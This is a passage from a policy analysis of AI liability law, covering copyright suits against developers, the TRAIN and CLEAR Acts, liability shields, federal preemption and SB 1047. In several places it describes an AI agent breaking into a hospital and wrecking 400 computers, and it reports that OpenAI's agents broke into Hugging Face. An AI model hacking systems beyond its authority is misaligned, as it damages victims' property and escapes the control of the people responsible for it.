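SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412 with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, argued that "the copyright owners need to know" if developers use their material, as SAG-AFTRA reported in 2025. But only the studio that owned a film, not its cast, could have sent a request about it. California's federation of unions and the Writers Guild of America West also supported the bill. The committee's list of supporters doesn't include the Center for AI Safety, Encode or the Future of Life Institute, although LASST has defended the state's summary law in court.

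The US Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would help owners whether or not they have registered their work. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work would swear a declaration, and a court clerk would issue a subpoena without a lawsuit. She would have to keep the records confidential, so they wouldn't help the next author. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court could sanction it and would presume that it had copied her work. The presumption wouldn't cover fair use, so a developer confident of its fair use defence would lose little by it. Members of both parties introduced a House version in January 2026, and Giella still counted the bill among Congress's proposals in late November.

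The US Senate's *CLEAR Act* (2026) would make developers file a notice at least 30 days before they release a model or use it commercially, even inside their own company. Fines would go to the Copyright Office and be capped at $2.5 million a year. Anthropic paid 600 times that amount in *Bartz*. An injunction is the more serious threat, because a court could order the developer to stop using a work until it filed the notice, which might mean withdrawing a finished model. After filing, the developer could continue using the work without a licence.

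mxdwn, an entertainment news site, reports that the CLEAR Act has the support of SAG-AFTRA, both Writers Guilds, the Authors Guild and the record companies' trade association. The Motion Picture Association didn't join them, because the film studios hadn't agreed on a position on AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill in February 2026, and PRIA's *CLEAR Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, shows no progress since. Like the TRAIN Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

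None of this would produce a safety test. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also exempts those reports from public-records requests, and 400 wrecked computers probably wouldn't count as a critical incident. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, four senators from both parties announced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Congress has passed neither. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would help the hospital more because it would require developers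 to keep their test results and logs.

Neither AB 412 nor the TRAIN Act has a similar rule. A developer that had already deleted its training data might have little to search or hand over.

Creators often want developers to delete training data. When Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in August 2026, they asked for the destruction of all infringing copies and an account of Claude's training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026). Someone investigating why an AI agent hacked a hospital might want the developer to keep everything, to check whether the model had learned the method from a hacking manual. A copyrighted textbook on computer security might matter to such an investigation, though song lyrics are unlikely to. A judge could satisfy both sides by having the developer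 seal a copy that only investigators could open.

The designs also conflict over secrecy. The CLEAR Act's database has to be public because any creator might need to check it, but a public log of the hospital break-in could teach other people how to repeat it.

### Two claims on the same money

Even with perfect evidence, copyright damages and accident damages depend on different things. Suppose a developer owes $3 billion for training on one million books, at roughly the *Bartz* rate, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion accident. A $50 million precaution would halve that chance.

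| What the developer has to lose in an accident | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion or more | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $2 billion, after paying $3 billion for the books | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

A rich developer buys the precaution because spending $50 million saves it $100 million. A developer with $5 billion doesn't buy it, because it couldn't pay the full damages anyway, and paying for the books makes the precaution even less worthwhile. Either developer owes the authors $3 billion, because the amount depends on how many books it copied, not on how safe its model is.

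Whether the company has paid the authors yet makes little difference, because once it is certain to owe them $3 billion, its shareholders have only $2 billion left to lose.

Copyright liability can change whether a company buys a safety precaution. In this example, the precaution is worth buying only if the developer has more than $10 billion to lose. A company with $12 billion would save $60 million and buy it. If the same company also owed authors $3 billion, it would have only $9 billion at stake and save $45 million, so it would skip the precaution. The $3 billion debt changes the decision only for companies worth between $10 billion and $13 billion, because poorer companies would skip the precaution anyway and richer ones would still buy it.

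The claimants also compete after an accident. If the $5 billion company caused the accident before it paid for the books, it would owe $23 billion in total. Bankruptcy courts normally divide what is left among ordinary creditors in proportion to their claims. The authors would get about $650 a book instead of $3,000, and the accident victims about 22 cents for each dollar they lost. If the company had already paid the authors in full, the victims would get 10 cents. So creators have good reason to settle early, at the possible expense of people who don't yet know they will have a claim. Claimants would recover an even smaller share of Weil's punitive damages, because in a liquidation US bankruptcy law generally pays them only after ordinary claims.

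Real copyright claims are large enough for this to matter to some companies. Music Business Worldwide counts five suits by music publishers against Anthropic by the end of August 2026, including the $3 billion one. Sony and Warner Chappell say Anthropic infringed "tens of thousands" of their songs, which would come to at least another $3 billion at the statutory maximum. Courts seldom award the maximum, though, and Anthropic is worth far more than the company in the example.

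Suno, an AI music company that investors valued at $5.4 billion in June 2026, is closer in size, but a music generator is very unlikely to cause a $20 billion accident. Most developers whose models might cause one are rich enough that copyright damages wouldn't change their decision about a $50 million precaution. The conflict is more likely to affect a smaller company that builds a powerful general-purpose model, or one whose finances are already weak.

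Compulsory insurance would remove much of the problem. If the developer had to insure against the whole $20 billion, taking the precaution would cut a premium that matched the risk from $200 million to $100 million, however little money the company had. The developer would then take the precaution, provided the insurer could check that it worked. The policy would also set aside money for accident victims that authors couldn't claim. Creators would have their own reason to support the requirement, because an insured accident would be less likely to bankrupt a company that owed them money. Neither the catastrophic harm bill nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires such insurance.

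### What a licence settles

A licence makes copying a novel an ordinary sale rather than a possible infringement. But licensing the novels used to train an agent would not stop it from breaking into a hospital. A developer can't buy permission from the strangers its agent might injure, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

In the music industry, some lawsuits against AI developers quickly led to licensing deals. In 2024 the three major record companies sued Suno and a rival, Udio, for "mass infringement". Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music* reports that Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner settled with both companies the next month. The settlements included licences for new AI models. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno was training on licensed music by September 2026. Sony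 had settled with neither company as of June.

Other rights holders have signed too:

- In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years, for use in its video generator Sora. OpenAI announced that Disney would also invest $1 billion in the company. OpenAI gave up Sora the following March and the two companies began winding down the deal, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes as entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licence fee.
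- The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal, reported in June 2026 by Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.
- Condé Nast, the magazine publisher, signed a multi-year licence with Meta, according to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Publishers can instead charge for letting a chatbot summarise their articles. Depending on its wording, such a deal might leave open a claim over past training.

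After these deals, rights holders treated the companies that paid them differently but still sued other AI companies. Universal sued Anthropic for a second time about three months after it licensed Udio. Warner's publishing arm sued Anthropic nine months after Warner licensed Suno. Disney was suing the image generator Midjourney while it had a licensing deal with OpenAI. Warner's licence also didn't protect Suno from other rights holders. Reservoir, a music company, sued Suno in October 2026 over songs by artists including Joni Mitchell and Johnny Cash, and sued Anthropic the same day (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*, 2026).

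Rights holders also remained interested in legislation. The record companies' trade association endorsed the CLEAR Act after two of its three largest members signed with AI companies. But many rights holders now seem to want better terms more than an end to training. The New York Times, for example, has joined a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

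The people who made the work may get nothing from a licence. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner for licensing its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians. The union says its contract entitles musicians to a payment when a label uses their recordings in a new way. It also says the labels refused to tell it which recordings they had licensed, and it wants a court to make them do so. Novelists and illustrators are asking developers for the same information. Universal replied that it makes AI deals to ensure that artists and songwriters get paid, and both labels said they would keep negotiating with the union.

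Licensing could also weaken the case for an alliance with catastrophic-risk advocates. Disney's stake would have made it a part-owner of OpenAI, so it would have lost money if a court ordered OpenAI to pay for an accident. The musicians' union says Universal and Warner will earn continuing revenue from the AI companies they licensed. A label in that position earns more when the developer sells more, so it may not want a rule that would slow the developer down. Screenwriters and session musicians who get no share don't have this conflict of interest.

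A licence for the whole industry would settle far more claims at once. Giella reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to consider a system that would let rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. If that worked, creators might get paid sooner than they would in court. Catastrophic-risk advocates would then have to pass their own liability bill without the support of people who had sued over AI training.

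### Whether copyright suits could still make AI safer

Catastrophic-risk advocates could reply that anything that makes AI development more expensive also slows it down. The worked example gives this some support. The developer owes $3 billion for the books but expects to pay only $200 million for accidents. A model that would earn $2.5 billion is worth building if the developer pays only for accidents, but not if it must also pay for the books.

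The cost of copyright liability would stop a harmless model as easily as a dangerous one. It is also a one-off cost, so once the developer has paid for the books, it has no reason to deploy the model less widely. Under strict liability, by contrast, each risky deployment would add to what the developer expected to pay. A developer with time to plan could also avoid most of the copyright cost by training on second-hand books, as *Bartz* allows.

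A court order to destroy a dataset or stop using a model could delay a developer longer than a fine, because the developer might have to train a new model. The delay might reduce the danger if the company spent the extra months on safety testing, but the company might instead cut its testing budget to pay for the new model. Its competitors would carry on unless they faced similar orders. Suno's experience suggests that a successful developer can adapt to a lawsuit without slowing down much. Suno changed what it trained on, and in June 2026 it announced that it had raised another $400 million.

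Copyright suits might also make developers more accountable in general. A company needs to know what is in its training data to answer creators' requests, and if it builds a searchable index for this, its safety staff could use the index to find any instructions for making a pathogen in the data. Sony and Warner Chappell have named Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann as defendants. Executives who could be personally liable for downloading books may ask more questions before they approve other shortcuts. Judges and lawyers would also gain experience with developers' internal records, which would help the hospital's lawyers later.

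There is little evidence for these effects so far. OpenAI had been fighting copyright suits for about three years when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company might have been more careless without those suits, but they did not lead it to contain its agents.

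## Liability shields and federal override

Creators, unions and catastrophic-risk advocates want different kinds of lawsuits, but they can all oppose laws that block lawsuits against developers without agreeing on damages, thresholds or record-keeping. They worry about liability shields, which protect developers from some lawsuits, often in return for meeting set conditions, and about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. State courts and legislatures made most of the law these groups rely on, including negligence and the right of publicity, so Congress could override much of it with one clause.

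Liability shields would affect the three groups less evenly than federal preemption would. The shields legislators have proposed since 2025 would mainly block lawsuits over accidents and bad professional advice. They would leave a novelist's copyright claim intact and make no difference to a displaced billing clerk, who has no claim anyway. Preemption could cancel state laws that each group wants to keep, and it has drawn much wider opposition.

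### Three shields

California's SB 813 and the federal RISE Act date from 2025, and Illinois's SB 3444 dates from 2026. The hospital in the table is the one where the AI agent wrecked 400 computers.

| | SB 813, original text | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Get a private body to certify the model | Publish technical documents and a guide to known failures | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report |
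| Claims the shield blocks | Personal injury and property damage | Errors when a professional uses the tool for a client | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Exceptions | Intentional misconduct | Recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud | Intentional or reckless harm |
| Could the hospital still sue the developer? | No, if the model had a certificate | Probably | Yes, because the damage is too small |

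Under SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, California's attorney general would have chosen private certifiers to check whether developers had taken "heightened care". A certificate would have protected deployers and users as well as the developer, even if they were negligent, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The hospital would therefore have lost its case against the debt-collection firm too. The attorney general couldn't have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. Certifiers competing for developers' business would also have had a reason to lower their standards.

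The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself. A group of academics and AI experts supported it, arguing that independent specialists could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. Groups representing consumers, children and lawyers for injured people opposed the immunity. In their example, an armed AI drone accidentally shoots down an airliner, and the drone's certified developer owes the families nothing. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill for other reasons, including vague standards and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. No union or creators' group appears in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents.

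At the hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with evidence. This protection is much weaker, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The protection would also no longer have covered the debt-collection firm.

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, *S. 2081* (2025), in June 2025. Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to read a scan, and the tool misses a tumour because the developer tested it badly. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient couldn't sue it for carelessness, only for recklessness or worse. She could still sue the doctor, but would recover nothing if the doctor had used the tool sensibly. The developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of finding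 a serious new way the tool could fail, and it could lose its immunity if a late update caused the harm.

The RISE Act might even have helped some creators, because one of the documents it requires for immunity, a model card, has to describe where the training data came from. In exchange for that disclosure, patients would in effect have lost their right to sue the developer. A developer could still have kept its sources secret by giving up the immunity. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

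### OpenAI and the Illinois bill

SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 by Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, would have protected developers from liability only in the worst cases. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The protection would have applied only to harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human involvement.

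SB 3444 would have excused developers that were merely careless if the harm exceeded certain thresholds. A developer that carelessly caused $900 million of property damage could have owed all of it, while one that caused $2 billion could have owed nothing. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish its safety protocol before release, with trade secrets blacked out. It could also have complied by accepting the European Union's rules for powerful models or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose.

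OpenAI supported the bill, mainly because it wanted consistent rules. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that might not make anyone safer. Jamie Radice, a company spokesperson, said bills like this reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasons for states to require the same safety reports, but not for victims to lose their claims, since a state can require the reports without changing negligence law.

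Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a safety group, opposed the bill. Scott Wisor, the project's policy director, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the poll question didn't mention the safety reports that developers would have to publish in return, so the poll probably overstates opposition to the bill. In April 2026 Cunningham said it was "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief.

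OpenAI changed its emphasis that month, telling Politico it wanted a consistent safety framework, with penalties for non-compliance similar to those in California and New York. But it didn't withdraw its support for the shield, and such penalties wouldn't compensate victims. Illinois legislators then passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

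### The case for a shield

A developer can't know in advance what a jury will call reasonable care, and juries in different states may disagree. With a certificate, the developer would know before release. This would probably help small companies most, because legal costs can ruin them even if they win. A related argument in Lummis's bill is that unclear liability discourages professionals from using tools that would help their clients.

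Shields can also reward safety work that the law doesn't otherwise encourage. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, so the expected harm is $10 million. Carelessness is hard to prove, so only one victim in five would win, and the developer expects to pay $2 million. Certification would cost $1.5 million, and the tests it requires would halve the risk. Without a shield, the tests would save the developer only $1 million, so it skips them. With a shield, certification saves it the whole $2 million, so it runs the tests and the expected harm falls by $5 million.

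A certified developer then has little reason to do more. If engineers find a $500,000 repair that would prevent another $3 million of expected harm, making it would save $600,000 for a developer that victims can still sue, but nothing for a certified one. A shield is also a weak reward when the developer has little liability to escape. If certification cost $3 million, such a developer would refuse it, although the tests would prevent $5 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would face the full $10 million and would run those tests without a shield.

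Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argues that developers already get much of the benefit of immunity. A company can tell a court that it followed a respected safety standard, and if the standard is good, this is strong evidence of care. On this view, immunity makes a difference mainly when the standard is too low. This is a good answer to developers' concern about being found careless, but it addresses their need for certainty less fully, because they still have to go to court. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, suggested compulsory insurance as one step for dealing with catastrophic harms. Developers would pay a premium instead of facing an unpredictable verdict, and victims would keep their claims.

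### The 2025 moratorium

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole area, even if it sets no federal rule of its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

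All three groups stood to lose from the moratorium. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed it because it threatened state rules on automated management and driverless vehicles. SAG-AFTRA, whose members had an interest in state laws against voice cloning such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also opposed it. The catastrophic-risk advocates Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted states to be able to pass safety laws while Congress did nothing.

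Creators, unions and catastrophic-risk advocates mostly campaigned separately, but the advocacy group Demand Progress got more than 100 organisations to back one letter, including the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents Google staff. State attorneys general, state legislators and some Republican governors also objected, and they may have influenced Republican senators more than any of these groups did.

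Blackburn, whose state is home to Nashville's music industry, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and voices. Performers might have kept the ELVIS Act, while states would have had to stop enforcing many rules that unions and safety advocates wanted. But the exemption covered only laws that didn't place an undue burden on AI, and critics said this made it nearly useless. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

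The campaign for preemption continued after the vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

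### Audits in exchange for state laws

The moratorium offered its opponents almost nothing in return, but the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that two House members released in June 2026, offered much more. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

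Catastrophic-risk advocates would have got independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. At least twice a year, these developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor to check whether they followed their safety plans and whether the plans were good enough. They would also have had to report serious incidents, and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. These duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

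When AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer's 60-day notice to workers would have had to describe the AI and estimate its share of the job losses, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A billing clerk would have learned that an AI agent had replaced her, but the notice wouldn't have entitled her to any more money.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to the clause quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). Trahan's office confirmed that this included AB 2013, the California law on training-data summaries. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, whereas the draft would concentrate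 disclosure on the largest and spare start-ups and open-source projects. But the reports required by the draft were about safety and would have given a novelist no information about her books.

The three-year ban would have deprived creators of AB 2013, a weak law. It doesn't define the "high-level" information it requires and includes no way to make developers comply, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The ban would have mattered more to creators because it would also have stopped California from replacing AB 2013 with something stronger, such as the failed AB 412, which would have let artists ask about particular works.

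The draft would have allowed most ordinary lawsuits because it preserved common-law remedies, product liability claims and copyright. The hospital could still have sued for negligence and the novelist for infringement. But a developer could have argued that a particular verdict conflicted with the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the statute preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose other restraints.

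The new liability laws that catastrophic-risk advocates want would have been more vulnerable to the draft. A state statute making developers strictly liable for training a dangerous model singles out AI development, so a court might well have found that the draft overrode it. A judge could still have imposed the same rule under common law, but the draft would have obstructed legislation, the route Weil thinks most likely to work.

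It also included a liability shield for licensed auditors, who would have been immune from claims over losses caused by the models they audited. If an auditor carelessly missed an agent's tendency to break into computers, the hospital could have sued the developer but not the auditor. Perhaps few firms would agree to audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but an immune auditor would have only its licence and reputation to lose.

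### Who accepted the bargain

Several safety groups rejected the June draft despite the audits. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft too weak to justify overriding the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that labour and industry groups also opposed the draft.

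These objections didn't always cover creators. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026), Carson's group warned about preempting state laws that protect "kids, workers, and consumers". It didn't list artists or writers, although AB 2013 was one of only two laws outside frontier safety that Trahan's office named for preemption.

The sponsors rewrote the safety part of the draft in seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office describes a much narrower override in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States couldn't add their own rules on disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing developers or reporting incidents, but generally applicable laws would remain in force. AB 2013 would probably remain in force too, because it concerns training data. A state could probably make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, because the override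 doesn't cover liability. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Many safety advocates now supported the new bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, considered it meaningfully better than the June draft but still saw important problems. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, also endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Fathom praised its private auditing, which Fathom had earlier promoted in SB 813. Unlike SB 813, the new bill did not pair auditing with immunity for developers.

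Most of this praise comes from *What They're Saying*, a selection of favourable comments that Trahan's office collected. Even so, it quotes no union or creators' group. Creators would have had little reason to oppose the new bill, but it gave them nothing either. Workers lost the draft's layoff notices, because the sponsors kept only the parts that concerned the Commerce Department. Safety advocates accepted a bill that met their main objections, as any of these groups might have done in their place. Some still disliked the override in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

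### The White House offer

The White House's own offer, made in June 2026, would have benefited different people. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes talks on a deal in which senators would have passed the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age checks for websites in return for a three-year block on state AI regulation. Blackburn led the work on the text.

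The package would have given performers a federal right over copies of their voices and faces. Catastrophic-risk advocates could have lost SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without getting any audits, and other workers could have lost state limits on automated management. The AFL-CIO supports NO FAKES but opposed the 2025 moratorium, so it would have faced an awkward choice. Free-speech groups objected publicly to the package, and the talks stalled before the unions had to choose.

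Preemption has not stopped some rights holders from praising a bill. AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026) reports that the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, thanked Blackburn for the copyright protections in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her proposal would also preempt certain state AI laws. A company that earns most of its money from federal copyright has much less to fear from preemption than a union that has spent years lobbying state legislatures.

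The White House package's effect on ordinary lawsuits depended on wording that Blackburn hadn't finished. A block on state AI "regulation" could have left negligence law alone if it covered only statutes and agency rules, but it could have reached much further if the final text included court-made duties.

### A federal duty of care

The Senate draft that Reuters reported in September 2026 sounds closer to what catastrophic-risk advocates want. It would impose a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models and require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of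 AI to design biological weapons.

Victims may not be able to sue under a duty of care in a federal statute. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. If only the secretary could enforce the duty, people hurt in an AI-assisted attack would gain no new claim. They might still benefit, because a state court could treat a breach of it as evidence of negligence.

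They could also end up worse off. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that burst in his artery. Federal law barred states from imposing different "requirements" on devices that regulators had approved, and the Supreme Court held that this blocked his negligence claim too. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it let a man sue over a boat propeller that had killed his wife, because that statute overrode only a state "law or regulation". If the senators barred state "requirements", as the device law did, the victims of a biological attack could lose their state claims and have only a regulator to rely on.

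The senators had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so nobody outside the talks could check the bill's terms. Reuters named Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar as negotiators, but no unions or creators' groups. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

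The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said that without a deal the committee couldn't take up a bill until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In October Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

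## Texts from safety campaigns that unions and artists backed

Unions and creators' groups were mostly absent from the federal bargaining over preemption, but they have been much more visible as supporters of two texts that catastrophic-risk advocates started. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set out in detail when a developer would be liable but did little for the interests of actors or service workers. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026, covers far more kinds of harm and leaves most of the legal choices open.

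### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Like the threshold in the catastrophic harm bill, these thresholds would have left out most image and music generators.

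Before training a model this large, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent that. It couldn't have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

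Critical harm meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime for a person
- other harms of comparable gravity

The bill never defined "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

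The developer's main duty was to take reasonable care, as in negligence. Under the bill, a court was to consider the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), business groups objected to liability "regardless of culpability". That description was mostly wrong, although a developer could have broken some procedural rules, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, without being careless about safety.

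Under the bill, only the attorney general could have sued a developer over an unsafe model. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, that would have been $50 million and then $150 million. The penalties would have gone to a state enforcement fund. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, but the bill didn't specify whether victims would receive those damages.

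The hospital with 400 ruined computers could not have sued under SB 1047, but the bill left its negligence claim intact and would have made that claim easier to prove. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, and keep their test results for five years after withdrawing a model. They would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions to it, which might have helped victims who didn't know whose system had harmed them.

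The bill also dealt with some ways of avoiding payment. It would have voided contracts that passed the developer's liability to its customers. If a group of companies had unreasonably structured itself to escape liability, a court could have made all of them pay. But the bill didn't require insurance, so it did nothing about developers that couldn't afford to pay.

### How amendments narrowed it

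Earlier versions of the bill went further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes one that covered models that performed similarly to one trained with 10²⁶ operations, however little they cost. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which sounded stricter than reasonable care, and executives who lied about compliance could have been guilty of perjury. Legislators had removed all three provisions by the end of August 2024.

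They also changed when a developer could face a penalty. Suppose a developer skips its safety tests and releases a model that has a 1% chance of hurting someone. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have sought the $50 million penalty as soon as the violation came to light. Under the final text, the violation had to cause death, injury, theft or property damage, or create an imminent threat to public safety. Without an imminent threat, the expected penalty falls from $50 million to $500,000. The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction if the violation was discovered before anyone was hurt.

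Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, and after the amendments it wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). Allowing penalties only after an accident weakened the bill most in the cases its sponsors cared about most, because such penalties do little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

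A few amendments made the bill stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding outside audits and removing an exemption for developers that had judged their own models safe.

### The actors and unions behind it

SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature. It wrote to Newsom on 9 September 2024, when he could only sign or veto the bill, so the union had no part in choosing reasonable care as the standard or the attorney general as the enforcer.

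In its letter, SAG-AFTRA described SB 1047's safeguards against cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union said its members already knew the dangers of AI from sexual deepfakes and the theft of their likenesses, and it called the bill "a measured first step". SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about either problem, but the union cited them as reasons to distrust the industry. The Verge suggests that the union and the women's groups that wrote at the same time saw strategic value in joining the coalition.

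On 24 September, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry published a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* lists Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, J.J. Abrams and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, among the signers. They thanked Newsom for two bills he had just signed on digital replicas of performers, then argued that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. To support this, they cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

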